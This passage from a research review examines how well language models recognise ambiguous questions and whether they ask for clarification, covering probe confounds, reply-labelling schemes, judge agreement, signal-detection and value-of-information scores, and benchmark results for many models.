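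Extra words don't guarantee a high score either. Wildenburg's more specific sentences also contained added words, yet probes on those pairs scored only slightly above chance. But many of the additions were as short as the word "cash", and the models were also much smaller.

### Transfer and the TriviaQA check

Zhang and colleagues could reply that their small probes transfer between AmbigQA and SituatedQA. But a length threshold learned on one dataset should also work on the other if the questions in both are similar in length.

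The small probes also classified most TriviaQA questions as clear. This result is more interesting than the first because nobody wrote those questions by lengthening ambiguous ones. However, quiz questions tend to be wordier than search queries because their writers pack in clues, so a probe that treats long questions as clear would get most of them right. Zhang and colleagues don't report the lengths, but if the trivia questions the probes mislabelled as ambiguous are mostly the short ones, the probes are probably measuring length.

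### Wording

Even a probe that did not use question length could succeed by detecting particular words, such as "as of", a year or a place name in SituatedQA. In some other datasets, a language model writes the vague versions, so a probe might detect the model's style.

A missing year or place does make some questions underspecified, so a probe that detects such an omission is partly detecting ambiguity. But whether a question needs a year or place depends on what it is about. "Who wrote Hamlet?" contains neither and needs neither, while the MVP question contains a year and is still ambiguous. A chatbot that asked for clarification whenever a question had no date would annoy users with unnecessary questions, and it would still name a basketball player without asking which league the user meant.

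### Controls that would settle it

Researchers could separate these explanations with fairly cheap experiments:

- Train a classifier on the number of tokens and nothing else. If it gets about 90% of the AmbigQA questions right, the one-position probes have shown nothing about ambiguity.
- Train a classifier on which words each question contains, ignoring their order (a "bag of words"). If a probe does no better than this, its accuracy is not evidence that the language model has worked anything out.
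- Leave the first token out of the average, along with any other token that has a massive activation. If the probe on position 2070 collapses but the full probe doesn't, there may be an ambiguity signal elsewhere in the hidden state.
- Match the lengths of the two groups, either by selecting questions or by padding the ambiguous ones with useless detail. "Who won MVP at the televised All-Star game in 2018?" has as many words as the NBA version and is as ambiguous as the original.
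- End every prompt with the same text and probe only the last token. The token itself then gives nothing away, although its hidden state could still reflect the length of what came before.
- Hold out some phrasings. For example, train the probe on questions that a year makes clear, and test it on questions that need a league or a country.
- Shuffle the labels before training. Accuracy on new questions should fall to about 50%, and if it doesn't, information is leaking from the training questions to the test questions.

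The last control, shuffling the labels, is worth running because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of 800 questions. But it can't show whether the probe detects ambiguity or only question length. Shuffling breaks the labels' connection with both, so the accuracy of a probe that measured only length would also fall to 50%, and the probe would appear to pass.

Zhang and colleagues report no control for question length or wording and no test with shuffled labels. The closest they come to testing on held-out phrasings is testing whether the probes transfer between datasets.

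The telescope experiment by Karamolegkou and colleagues does much better because it keeps the length roughly constant and doesn't average over tokens. Probes on the final token also started near 50% before the first layer and improved in later layers, as they should if the prompts end the same way and the model brings in information from earlier words. But the experiment has no held-out phrasings, because every sentence is a variant of the same one.

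Kaide's probes on block-building instructions used particular points in the text, such as the end of the prompt, so they avoid the problem with averaging. The task would also allow an unusually strict control, since researchers could keep the instruction identical and change only the number of towers in the grid. The grid descriptions would still differ, but using the same number of blocks in both could match their length.

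### What survives

The claim that Mistral has a neuron for ambiguity probably doesn't hold. The corresponding claims about Llama and Gemma are doubtful until someone checks where massive activations occur in those models.

It is less clear whether the full probes detect ambiguity or question length. In Mistral, the full probe beat position 2070 by only three percentage points on AmbigQA, but the other 4,095 positions might still detect ambiguity quite well by themselves. Or they might contain more copies of the length signal, since the first token contributes a constant divided by T at every position. Retraining the probe on length-matched questions, with the first token left out, would show which is true.

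The telescope result is now the best evidence that a model's hidden states represent a second reading, though it covers only one sentence pattern and the test sets are small. The arithmetic about averages doesn't affect Kaide's results either, but some concerns about wording still apply to them, and they mix ambiguous instructions with impossible ones.

On search questions, probes score above 90%, while models do little better than chance when asked. This gap looked like evidence that the models fail to use a signal they have. If the probes measure length, there may be no such gap. A model that names a basketball player might not have represented the other leagues, in which case its ambiguity signal is missing rather than unused or outweighed.

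## How acting on ambiguity is measured

Even if a probe did detect ambiguity, researchers would still have to measure whether the model acts on it, and counting the clarifying questions the model asks is not enough.

### Sorting the replies

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, sorted chatbot replies into seven types: direct answer, refusal, hedge, clarify, interrogate, blank and miscellaneous. A hedge gives several answers that each depend on something the user left out. A reply is "clarify" if it contains up to three questions and "interrogate" if it contains more, since a user who wants a film recommendation probably doesn't want to answer a long list of questions.

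*It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) adapts this scheme but uses "hedging" differently. Ellinger and Groh mentioned a few things to a model, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and then asked "Why can it fly?" They count a reply as a hedge if its wording is speculative, such as "if you meant the owl". They call a reply that confidently explains how both helicopters and owls fly an "answer attempt", but Herlihy and colleagues would probably call it a hedge. Hedging rates from the two papers therefore aren't comparable.

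Other researchers use only two categories. In *AbstentionBench*, a collection of over 35,000 unanswerable questions, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) count a reply as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer in any way, including by expressing uncertainty or adding caveats. In one of their examples, a user says their dog was prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give her. "I can't answer that" and "How much does she weigh?" would both count as abstentions, but only the second helps the user work out the dose.

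Applied to the All-Star question, the definitions would probably give these labels:

| Reply | Herlihy and colleagues | Ellinger and Groh | Kirichenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names one player | Direct response | Answer attempt | Not abstention |
| Names one player "if you mean the NBA" | Direct response | Hedging | Abstention |
| Gives the winner for each league | Hedge | Answer attempt | Unclear |
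| Asks which league | Clarify | Clarification | Abstention |
| Declines to answer | Refuse | Refusal | Abstention |

Counting refusals and clarifying questions together makes sense for studying whether models give definite answers that they can't support. It works less well for studying whether they act on ambiguity, because a model that replied "I don't know" to every ambiguous question would score as well as one that asked about the league. Zhang and colleagues also counted the two together, so more abstention in their experiments doesn't necessarily mean more clarifying questions.

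Su and Cardie let the categories overlap. A reply that names a player and then asks whether the user meant basketball counts as both an answer and a clarifying question. This avoids forcing mixed replies into one category, but a polite question added after a wrong answer counts as much as a question asked instead of answering.

### Checking the judge

There are usually too many replies to label by hand, so researchers have a language model label them and compare this "judge" with people on a sample. The percentage of agreement can be misleading when clarifying questions are rare. Suppose that 10 of 200 replies contain one and the judge misses them all. It still agrees with a careful human on 190 replies, or 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

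κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if the human and the judge assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as they actually did. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. For the judge that never finds a question, p_o and p_e are both 95%, so κ is 0.

Ellinger and Groh's judge matched one author's labels on 98% of 500 replies, with a kappa of 0.916. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 76%, which is high because most of the replies were answer attempts.

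High overall agreement can also hide errors in the categories that matter most. Herlihy and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 81% of 280 replies. It recognized 29 of the 31 clarifying replies but also gave that label to 9 others. It recognized only 37 of the 57 hedges and 2 of the 5 refusals. Its counts would therefore overstate how often the chatbot asks for clarification and understate how often it hedges.

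A judge's false positives distort the measured rate most when the behaviour is rare. If a model asks a clarifying question in 5% of its replies, and the judge finds all of these but also flags 5% of the other replies, the measured rate will be almost 10%. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge, a small Llama model, correctly classified 88% of a hand-labelled sample. That is probably accurate enough to distinguish abstention rates of 30% and 60%, but not 3% and 6%.

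Human labels also need checking. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when AI agents should hold back, had three people label 200 replies, and all three agreed on 91.5% of them. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.865. Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that rare labels distort less, was 0.903. The two values are close because about 32% of replies were abstentions, so neither label was rare. The judge disagreed with the human majority on four replies, labelling all four as abstentions when the majority had not.

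Judging whether a clarification is good is harder than recognising one. *Abstain-R1* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on 100 clarifications with people's and found 86% agreement. The judge had approved 50 of the clarifications and rejected the other 50, so chance agreement was 50% and kappa works out at 0.72. The judge was stricter than the people and often rejected borderline clarifications that they found useful.

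### Hits and false alarms

Once the replies have labels, the simplest score is the clarification rate on ambiguous questions, also known as the hit rate:

H = ambiguous questions the model asks about / all ambiguous questions

By itself, this rewards a model for asking about everything. The false-alarm rate is the same calculation for clear questions:

F = clear questions the model asks about / all clear questions

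The difference, H − F, is 1 for a model that asks about every ambiguous question and no clear ones. It is 0 for a model that asks equally often about both. Here are three invented models, each tested on 100 ambiguous and 100 clear questions:

| Model | Asks about ambiguous | Asks about clear | H | F | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 60 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Always asks | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
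| Eager | 90 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Ranking by hit rate alone puts the model that always asks in first place, although its questions give no information about which requests are ambiguous. Ellinger and Groh's main score has a similar problem. It counts every clarifying question as correct, even when only one of the things mentioned can fly, so a model that always asked would get 100%. Their second score, for replies that mention all the things that fit and nothing else, partly makes up for this.

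*CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for teaching agents when to ask. It plots how often several methods ask about vague instructions against how accurately they judge whether an instruction is vague. Methods that ask at similar rates can differ substantially in accuracy.

Precision, the share of a model's questions that are about ambiguous requests, falls when the model asks unnecessary questions, but it also depends on the mix of requests in the test. With 100 ambiguous and 100 clear requests, a model that always asks has a precision of 50%. With only 20 clear requests, the same behaviour gives a precision of 83%. H and F don't change with the mix, so they are safer for comparing results across benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall, their equivalent of H, because they found that precision was generally high. That finding would be easier to interpret alongside F.

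The selective and eager models have the same H − F but behave quite differently. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, describes this with two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model's behaviour separates ambiguous from clear questions. The criterion, c, measures the model's bias against asking. Both models have a d′ of 1.53, but c is 0.51 for the selective model and −0.51 for the eager model.

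Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a real pair like this in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, which tested whether models call a software tool when they should. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies (the average of H and 1 − F) of 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

These scores can help explain why a model fails to ask. If the model's signal of ambiguity is outweighed, c should be high and d′ positive. If the signal is missing or unused, d′ should be near 0. However, c reflects every kind of bias. Dong and colleagues reworded their questions so that "No" meant acting, and found that in four of the models they tested, reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No". Researchers who ask models whether a question is ambiguous could reword their prompts in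 the same way.

None of these scores helps much when a model almost never asks. If H and F are both 0, z is infinite and d′ is undefined. Even when both are a few per cent, a difference between them could easily be due to chance. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), which has models place pieces according to a partner's instructions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to show whether they asked at the right times. A low clarification rate therefore doesn't show that a model is insensitive to ambiguity. To test that, researchers would have to make the model more willing to ask and then see which prompts it asks about.

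### Asking when the model itself flags a question

Comparing H with a model's recognition rate still doesn't show whether the model asks about the questions it recognises as ambiguous. Suppose two models each recognise 70 of 100 ambiguous questions when asked outright, and each ask for clarification on 60 by default. The first asks for clarification on 56 of the 70 it recognises (80%) and 4 of the other 30 (13%), so it is far more likely to ask when it recognises the ambiguity. The second does so on 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30, so it asks 60% of the time whether or not it recognises the ambiguity.

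The score that captures this is

P(ask | flagged) − P(ask | not flagged)

where "flagged" means that the same model called the question ambiguous, or that a probe on its hidden states did. It is 0.67 for the first model and 0 for the second. Researchers should calculate it separately for ambiguous and clear questions. Otherwise it could be positive just because both flags and questions are more common for ambiguous requests.

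Overall rates set an upper limit on the first term. Most of the models that Su and Cardie tested recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions, and none asked about more than roughly 5%. A model that recognised 60% and asked about 5% therefore asked about at most about one in twelve of the questions it recognised as ambiguous. This shows a large gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it, but not whether the model's few clarifying questions depended on its own judgement of ambiguity.

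*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* uses a measure closer to the score above. It compares each model's behaviour with the spread of its stated beliefs about which piece its partner meant. All three models were more likely to hold off placing a piece when their beliefs were more spread out. However, a model can hold off without asking a question. The correlation also doesn't show that the beliefs caused the behaviour, because an obvious gap in an instruction could separately lead a model to report uncertainty and to hold off.

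With a probe as the flag, the score is meaningful only if the probe detects ambiguity and not question length.

### When people ask

Under H and F, asking about any ambiguous request counts as correct, but people don't ask about every ambiguity. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues in which one person (the architect) tells another (the builder) what to construct from blocks in the game Minecraft. Experts had marked 16 references to objects as ambiguous, such as "the red end" when this could mean either end of a row. The builders asked about none of them. Given the same dialogues, Llama 3.3 70B asked relevant questions about 5 of the references, and a small DeepSeek reasoning model did so for 3.

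This isn't quite a fair comparison, because the prompt told the models that they must include a question if an instruction might be unclear, and nobody told the builders that. It also covers only sixteen cases. But the builders were generally willing to ask questions. The dialogues contain 182 clarifying questions, typically about gaps in the task, such as which colour to use, and 218 requests for confirmation, such as "like that?" Builders often acted on their best guess and then checked, which is sensible when a misplaced block is easy to remove. However, one builder who guessed what "the same thing on the other side" meant had to rebuild extensively, while a model asked how to mirror the blocks.

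People seem to ask more when an instruction is ambiguous and when a mistake would be serious. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had participants imagine following an instruction, such as fetching a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask when there were two options than when there was one. A third option made no further difference. They also rated themselves slightly more likely to ask and less likely to just act when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

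In another of their experiments, a customer who might want either cocktails or soft drinks asks a bartender "What drinks do you have?" Participants who were unsure which the customer wanted tended to list all the drinks if the bar had only a few, and to ask if it had more. They were responding to imagined situations, and people may be less willing to interrupt a real conversation. Still, the results support treating a list of winners by league as a good reply to the All-Star question, rather than as a failure to ask.

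### The value of a question

Decision theory offers a rule for when asking is worthwhile. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, a different team with the same first two surnames, apply it to language models. Let b(θ) be the probability the model gives to each possible intention θ, and U(θ, a) the value of action a if θ is what the user wants. The value of acting now is that of the best available action:

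V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

A question q can get various answers y, each of which would change the model's beliefs to b_y. The value of the information is how much better the model expects to do after hearing the answer:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

The model should ask question q if VoI(q) is greater than c, the penalty for asking. This test differs from the criterion above. If several questions pass, the model should ask the one with the largest VoI(q) − c.

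For the All-Star question, suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to basketball, 30% to baseball and 20% to hockey. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking subtracts 0.1. Naming the basketball player scores 0.5 on average. If the model can correctly name all three winners, asking first guarantees a correct answer, which scores 1 before the penalty. The gain of 0.5 exceeds the 0.1 penalty, so the model should ask.

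If the model can also list all three winners, that answer is worth 0.95 because the user has to read slightly more. Asking would gain only 0.05 over the list, so the model should give the list. For "She's from Boston", if the model is 98% sure that the speaker means the city in Massachusetts, asking gains only 0.02, so the model shouldn't ask. But if a correct answer were worth 10, asking would gain 0.2 and the model should ask. Dong and colleagues vary the value of a correct answer in the same way in their tests, where a correct guess of an animal is worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10.

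*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses essentially the same rule and compares it with choosing questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. The two rules can lead to different choices because some uncertainty doesn't affect what the model should do. If the model is going to list all three winners anyway, finding out which league the user follows would reduce its uncertainty without improving the reply much.

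The rule's weakness as a scoring method is that someone has to choose the numbers. A researcher who sets the penalty for asking at 0.6 in the All-Star example would conclude that naming a basketball player is correct. Instead of setting a penalty, Zhang and Choi let a system ask about a fixed share of requests, say 10%, and measure how much its accuracy improves. A system scores higher if it asks about the requests where an answer helps most.

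The benefit of clarification also depends on how often users mean each reading. In Zhang and Choi's tests on AmbigQA, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy by 18 percentage points when every reading counted equally, but by only 10 when readings were weighted by how people had originally answered the questions. GPT-3's first guess was already right much more often under the weighted scoring. The smaller Llama 2 7B didn't show this pattern, gaining 13 points with equal weighting and 14 with the weighted scoring. Still, a benchmark that counts rare readings as heavily as common ones can exaggerate how much a model loses by not asking.

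Scoring only the first reply undervalues clarifying questions, because they don't answer anything yet. When Herlihy and colleagues simulated whole conversations about films, chatbots that began with a clarifying question had made no recommendations after one turn. After two turns, their recommendations tended to fit the user's wishes better than those of chatbots that had answered straight away, especially when the original request was very vague. However, the simulated users always answered patiently, which real users might not.

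### Ambiguity for a particular model

The scoring methods above mostly rely on annotators to say which questions are ambiguous. *What Is a Clarification?* proposes instead using the set of answers the model can reach.

The paper's method, CircleClar, estimates this set without access to hidden states. It prompts the model six times to list every plausible answer and combines the lists. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should have only that answer, such as one that specifies the league. The model then answers the clarified question ten times. CircleClar keeps the answer if it is the most common reply and appears at least six times. The model should abstain if CircleClar keeps no answers, give the answer if it keeps one, and ask for clarification if it keeps two or more.

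To find out which answers each model could reach, the researchers gave it clarified questions from the datasets and kept the correct answers it gave consistently. They also checked 100 questions by hand, most from AmbigQA, because they found many errors in the original labels. For example, AmbigQA treats "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous by adding different years to it, although "latest" already settles the date. A model that answers this question directly would lower the measured hit rate even though it isn't ignoring any ambiguity.

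CircleClar recovered the answer sets best in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On the hand-checked questions with GPT-5.4-mini, its average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 74%, against 64% for the best alternative. With the stronger GPT-5.5, the alternative scored 78% and CircleClar 69%. CircleClar was also the best overall at predicting when a question was ambiguous for a given model, while most of the other methods did little better than guessing. Some of this advantage may come from the test, since CircleClar and the reference sets both rely on whether a model answers clarified questions consistently.

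A more basic objection, which the paper acknowledges, is that the definition leaves out readings that a model recognises but can't answer. Suppose a model knows all three sports have All-Star games but remembers only the basketball winner. CircleClar would find one answer and recommend giving it. A user asking about hockey would then get the wrong player, even though the model could have said it was assuming basketball. Any judgement of whether a model acts on what it represents should consider the readings it recognises as well as the answers it knows.

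### Ambiguity and ignorance in repeated samples

A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. Researchers group answers with the same meaning and calculate the entropy:

E = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. If every sample gives the same answer, E is 0. If the samples split evenly among three answers, E is log₂ 3, or about 1.58.

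Suppose a model has learned the names of all three All-Star winners and gives each a third of the time. The entropy of its answers is 1.58 bits. If someone asks who won a village chess tournament in 1931 and the model gives three made-up names equally often, the entropy is also 1.58 bits. But this question is clear and the model lacks the answer, so asking the user for clarification wouldn't help. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

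Low entropy can also be misleading. If a model names the basketball player every time, its answers have an entropy of 0 even though the question is ambiguous.

In practice, models' ignorance is often a bigger problem than ambiguity. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found both kinds of variation in models' sampled answers. Models' direct answers were often wrong, but often the models lacked the facts to answer even a clarified question. Under the value-of-information rule, too, asking isn't worthwhile when the model is unlikely to know the answer. If the model in the All-Star example had only a 10% chance of knowing the winner in any league, guessing basketball would be worth 0.05 and asking first would be worth 0.1. The gain of 0.05 would be smaller than the penalty for asking.

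One way to separate the two is to clarify the question and sample again. ICE, the method that beat CircleClar with GPT-5.5, has the model write several clarified versions and answer each one. The ambiguity is then the part of the entropy that disappears:

ambiguity = entropy over all the answers − average entropy within each clarified version

For the All-Star question, specifying the league removes the variation, so the ambiguity is 1.58 − 0 = 1.58. For the chess tournament, the model can't recall the answer however the question is worded, so the variation stays the same and the ambiguity is 1.58 − 1.58 = 0. Zhang and Choi's method, Intent-Sim, instead measures how much a simulated user's replies to a clarifying question vary. A model can predict that users might reply "basketball" or "hockey" even if it can't name the winner of either award.

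## What models say about ambiguous questions and how they answer them

The most direct comparison of recognition with default behaviour comes from Su and Cardie. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 that annotators had marked as ambiguous and 425 that they had marked as clear, and gave them to ten models. Each model answered the questions in one test and judged whether they were ambiguous in another. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, then labelled the answers, noting any that contained a refusal or a clarifying question. Su and Cardie ran everything with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages. These are the results without passages:

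| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Difference (points) | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 23.7 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 18.4 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 9.1 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 4.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 11.1 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
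| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 19.8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 24.4 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 7.1 | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Most models answered over 95% of the questions and almost never refused. Su and Cardie use the phrase "knowing but not showing" for the gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking for clarification.

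### How much the models recognise

Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o correctly identified 80% of the ambiguous questions, but that is much less impressive given that it also called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. Su and Cardie report both rates but not the difference between them, which averages only 12 points across the models. With this many questions, a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. The differences for GPT-3.5 Turbo and both Qwen models fall below that, so there is no good evidence that these models recognised ambiguity at all.

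Even GPT-4.1 is poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. Of the questions it called ambiguous, 66% were, compared with 57.5% of all questions in the sample. If it asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would do so for about half of the clear questions, which would annoy users. So it is probably desirable that models don't always ask when they judge a question ambiguous.

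GPT-4 appears much worse than GPT-4o at recognising ambiguity mainly because it applies the label less readily. Their sensitivity (d′) is almost the same, at 0.53 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4's criterion for calling a question ambiguous is much higher, at 1.30 compared with −0.58.

The models also judged 2,460 clarified rewrites of the ambiguous questions. Qwen2.5 14B called 70% of the originals and 49% of the rewrites ambiguous, a difference of 20 points. The difference was only 1.5 points between the originals and questions that were clear to begin with. For Qwen2.5 7B, the corresponding differences were 22 and 5 points. These two models may have been responding to the extra detail in the rewrites, which is also the main worry about probes trained on such pairs. GPT-4.1 did better, separating the ambiguous originals from both kinds of clear question by about 23 points.

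Some of the models' apparent mistakes are annotation errors, as with the AmbigQA questions that Lee and colleagues reclassified as unambiguous. But models recognized ambiguity even less well in an independent test. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked three open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters whether AmbigQA questions were ambiguous, and scored each question by the probability of "yes". The models' AUROC, the chance that a random ambiguous question scores higher than a random clear one, was 0.50 to 0.55, where guessing gives 0.50. For a model that only answers yes or no, 0.55 corresponds to a 10-point difference in the table above.

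### Whether asking depends on the model's own judgement

GPT-4.1 called about 434 ambiguous questions ambiguous in one of Su and Cardie's tests and asked for clarification roughly twice in the other. The paper doesn't link the two tests question by question, but these totals mean the model acted on at most one in 200 of those judgements.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a partial exception. It asked clarifying questions about roughly 13 ambiguous questions and 1 clear one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. It also had the largest difference in the judging test. This is consistent with a weak signal outweighed by a preference for answering, though 14 clarifying questions are limited evidence.

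An appendix table gives the models' accuracy under a setting labelled "refuse if ambiguous". If this setting told the models to refuse ambiguous questions, GPT-4.1 mostly didn't. It answered 52% of the ambiguous questions correctly, but could have got at most 24.5% if it had refused all those it called ambiguous in the judging test. The table lists Claude 4.5 models where the rest of the paper has Claude 3.5, so it is unclear which generation the Claude results describe.

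The answering test may also understate how often models reveal ambiguity. Su and Cardie print the judging prompt but not the answering prompt, and they describe the task as answering the question directly. If the answering prompt instructed models to do that, it would have discouraged clarifying questions. Their labels also have no category for a reply that lists the winner for each league or says which league it assumes, so such replies count as plain answers.

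GPT-5 nano's labels are not fully consistent. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as refusals. By the paper's definitions, at least 99.2% of the replies should then be labeled as answers and nothing else, but GPT-5 nano gave that label to only 91.7%. The discrepancy is about as large for clear questions, so it probably doesn't come from GPT-4.1 reacting to ambiguity. Even if every inconsistently labeled reply contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would have asked for clarification on fewer than 10% of the ambiguous questions.

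A low clarification rate is also normal for human assistants. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat and found that the assistants clarified in 2% of their turns, while users clarified in 6% of theirs. In a comparison dataset where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in 2% of turns. A more worrying difference is that users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the chatbots, but in only 3% with the human assistants. This suggests that the human assistants needed fewer questions because they guessed better, although the tasks differed and the chatbots may have had harder requests.

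### What retrieved passages change

Giving the models Wikipedia passages made them ask for clarification even less often. The average clarification rate on ambiguous questions fell from 1.2% to 0.4%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate, the highest, fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. Accuracy rose from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones.

The passages made models better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, but also less likely to ask about either. GPT-4o's hit rate on ambiguous questions fell from 80% to 62%, while its false-alarm rate on clear ones fell further, from 62% to 36%. The gap between the two rates grew in nine of the ten models, and the average gap rose from 12 points to 21. Su and Cardie argue that the passages act as a superficial cue that a question is answerable, since they did little to help models identify ambiguous questions.

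One explanation is that Haiku may have asked many of its original clarifying questions because it lacked the answer, which the passages then supplied. It asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions without passages and only 0.5% with them. The few clarifying questions it still asked were much more selective, with about 14 in response to ambiguous questions and 2 in response to clear ones.

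Passages may also make ambiguity harder to notice by making one reading easy to answer. An article about the NBA All-Star game does not conflict with the question "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?", so a model can answer from it without considering hockey. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) reports this kind of failure in newer models that search the web, including Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two were better at noticing false claims in questions than names that could refer to several things. Search results tend to contradict a false claim, but with ambiguous names, models were more likely to follow one plausible reading too early.

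### Newer models

Newer models than those Su and Cardie tested also answer before asking for clarification. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,142 ambiguous AmbigQA questions with 3,649 readings in total. In each conversation, a simulated user had one reading in mind, answered any clarifying question about it, and corrected the model if it assumed a different one. The prompt gave no hint that the questions were ambiguous.

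Both models usually tried to answer in their first turn. They made 0.8 to 0.9 wrong assumptions per conversation and rarely repeated a question or asked an irrelevant one. Only 31 to 32% of conversations had none of these three problems. A model that always guessed and matched exactly one reading of each question would also score 31% (1,142 / 3,649). This scoring is a bit harsh because it counts a list of answers as a series of guesses and gives no credit for covering every reading.

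GPT-5.4 can evidently ask about ambiguity, but a general instruction to do so didn't make it ask well. When Dutta and colleagues told it to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 and the share of problem-free conversations fell to 25%.

*IdeaAMBIG* (2026) suggests that models still have trouble with harder material at least partly because they don't recognize what is ambiguous. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol on research proposals that each omitted a decision needed to carry them out. The model asked good questions when the prompt identified the gap, but when it had to find the gap itself, its questions tended to be cautious but insufficient, or about the wrong thing.

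### Asking at a known price

It is hard to say when a model should have asked for clarification of a factual question, because the penalty for asking is rarely stated. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) built a game with a stated penalty. A model places coloured blocks on a grid, following instructions from two scripted speakers, "Pragmatic Pia" and "Literal Lisa". Each speaker gives 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out either a colour or the number of blocks.

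When an instruction leaves out a detail, the natural guess is that it matches the last structure built. After "Stack three blue blocks", an instruction to stack two blocks probably means blue ones. This guess is always right for Pia, but it is right for only 4 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. The model sees the intended structure after every attempt, so it can learn which speaker the guess works for.

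In one experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.28 lower, and Claude Opus 4.5's was only 0.1 lower. Ratings for complete instructions did not depend on the speaker, so the models were not simply giving lower ratings to everything Lisa said. However, Bila and colleagues had excluded two models, Llama 3 70B and Grok 4.1, because their confidence was always near the maximum. The results therefore describe models chosen partly because their ratings responded to ambiguity.

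In a second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction instead of giving ratings. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. The answer was always truthful, so asking and then building correctly earned a net 5 points. If p is the chance that a guess is right, guessing earns 10p − 10(1 − p) points on average, so asking is better when p is below 0.75. Once the ideal builder has learned how the two speakers differ, it asks Lisa about every incomplete instruction and Pia about none. For Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions, always asking earns 60 points, while always making the natural guess loses 40. For Pia's, guessing earns 120 points and asking earns 60.

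| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this. GPT-5.1, whose confidence had best distinguished the speakers, almost never asked. It would have built 80% correctly by always making the natural guess, so it seems to have lost points by departing from that guess. Gemini asked about nearly every gap, regardless of the speaker, and lost almost 60 points on unnecessary questions to Pia. Claude asked Lisa only one more question than Pia.

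A general inability to ask questions does not easily explain these results. In a pilot where questions were free, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction. Putting a price on questions made GPT-5.1 stop asking entirely, when it should have stopped only with Pia.

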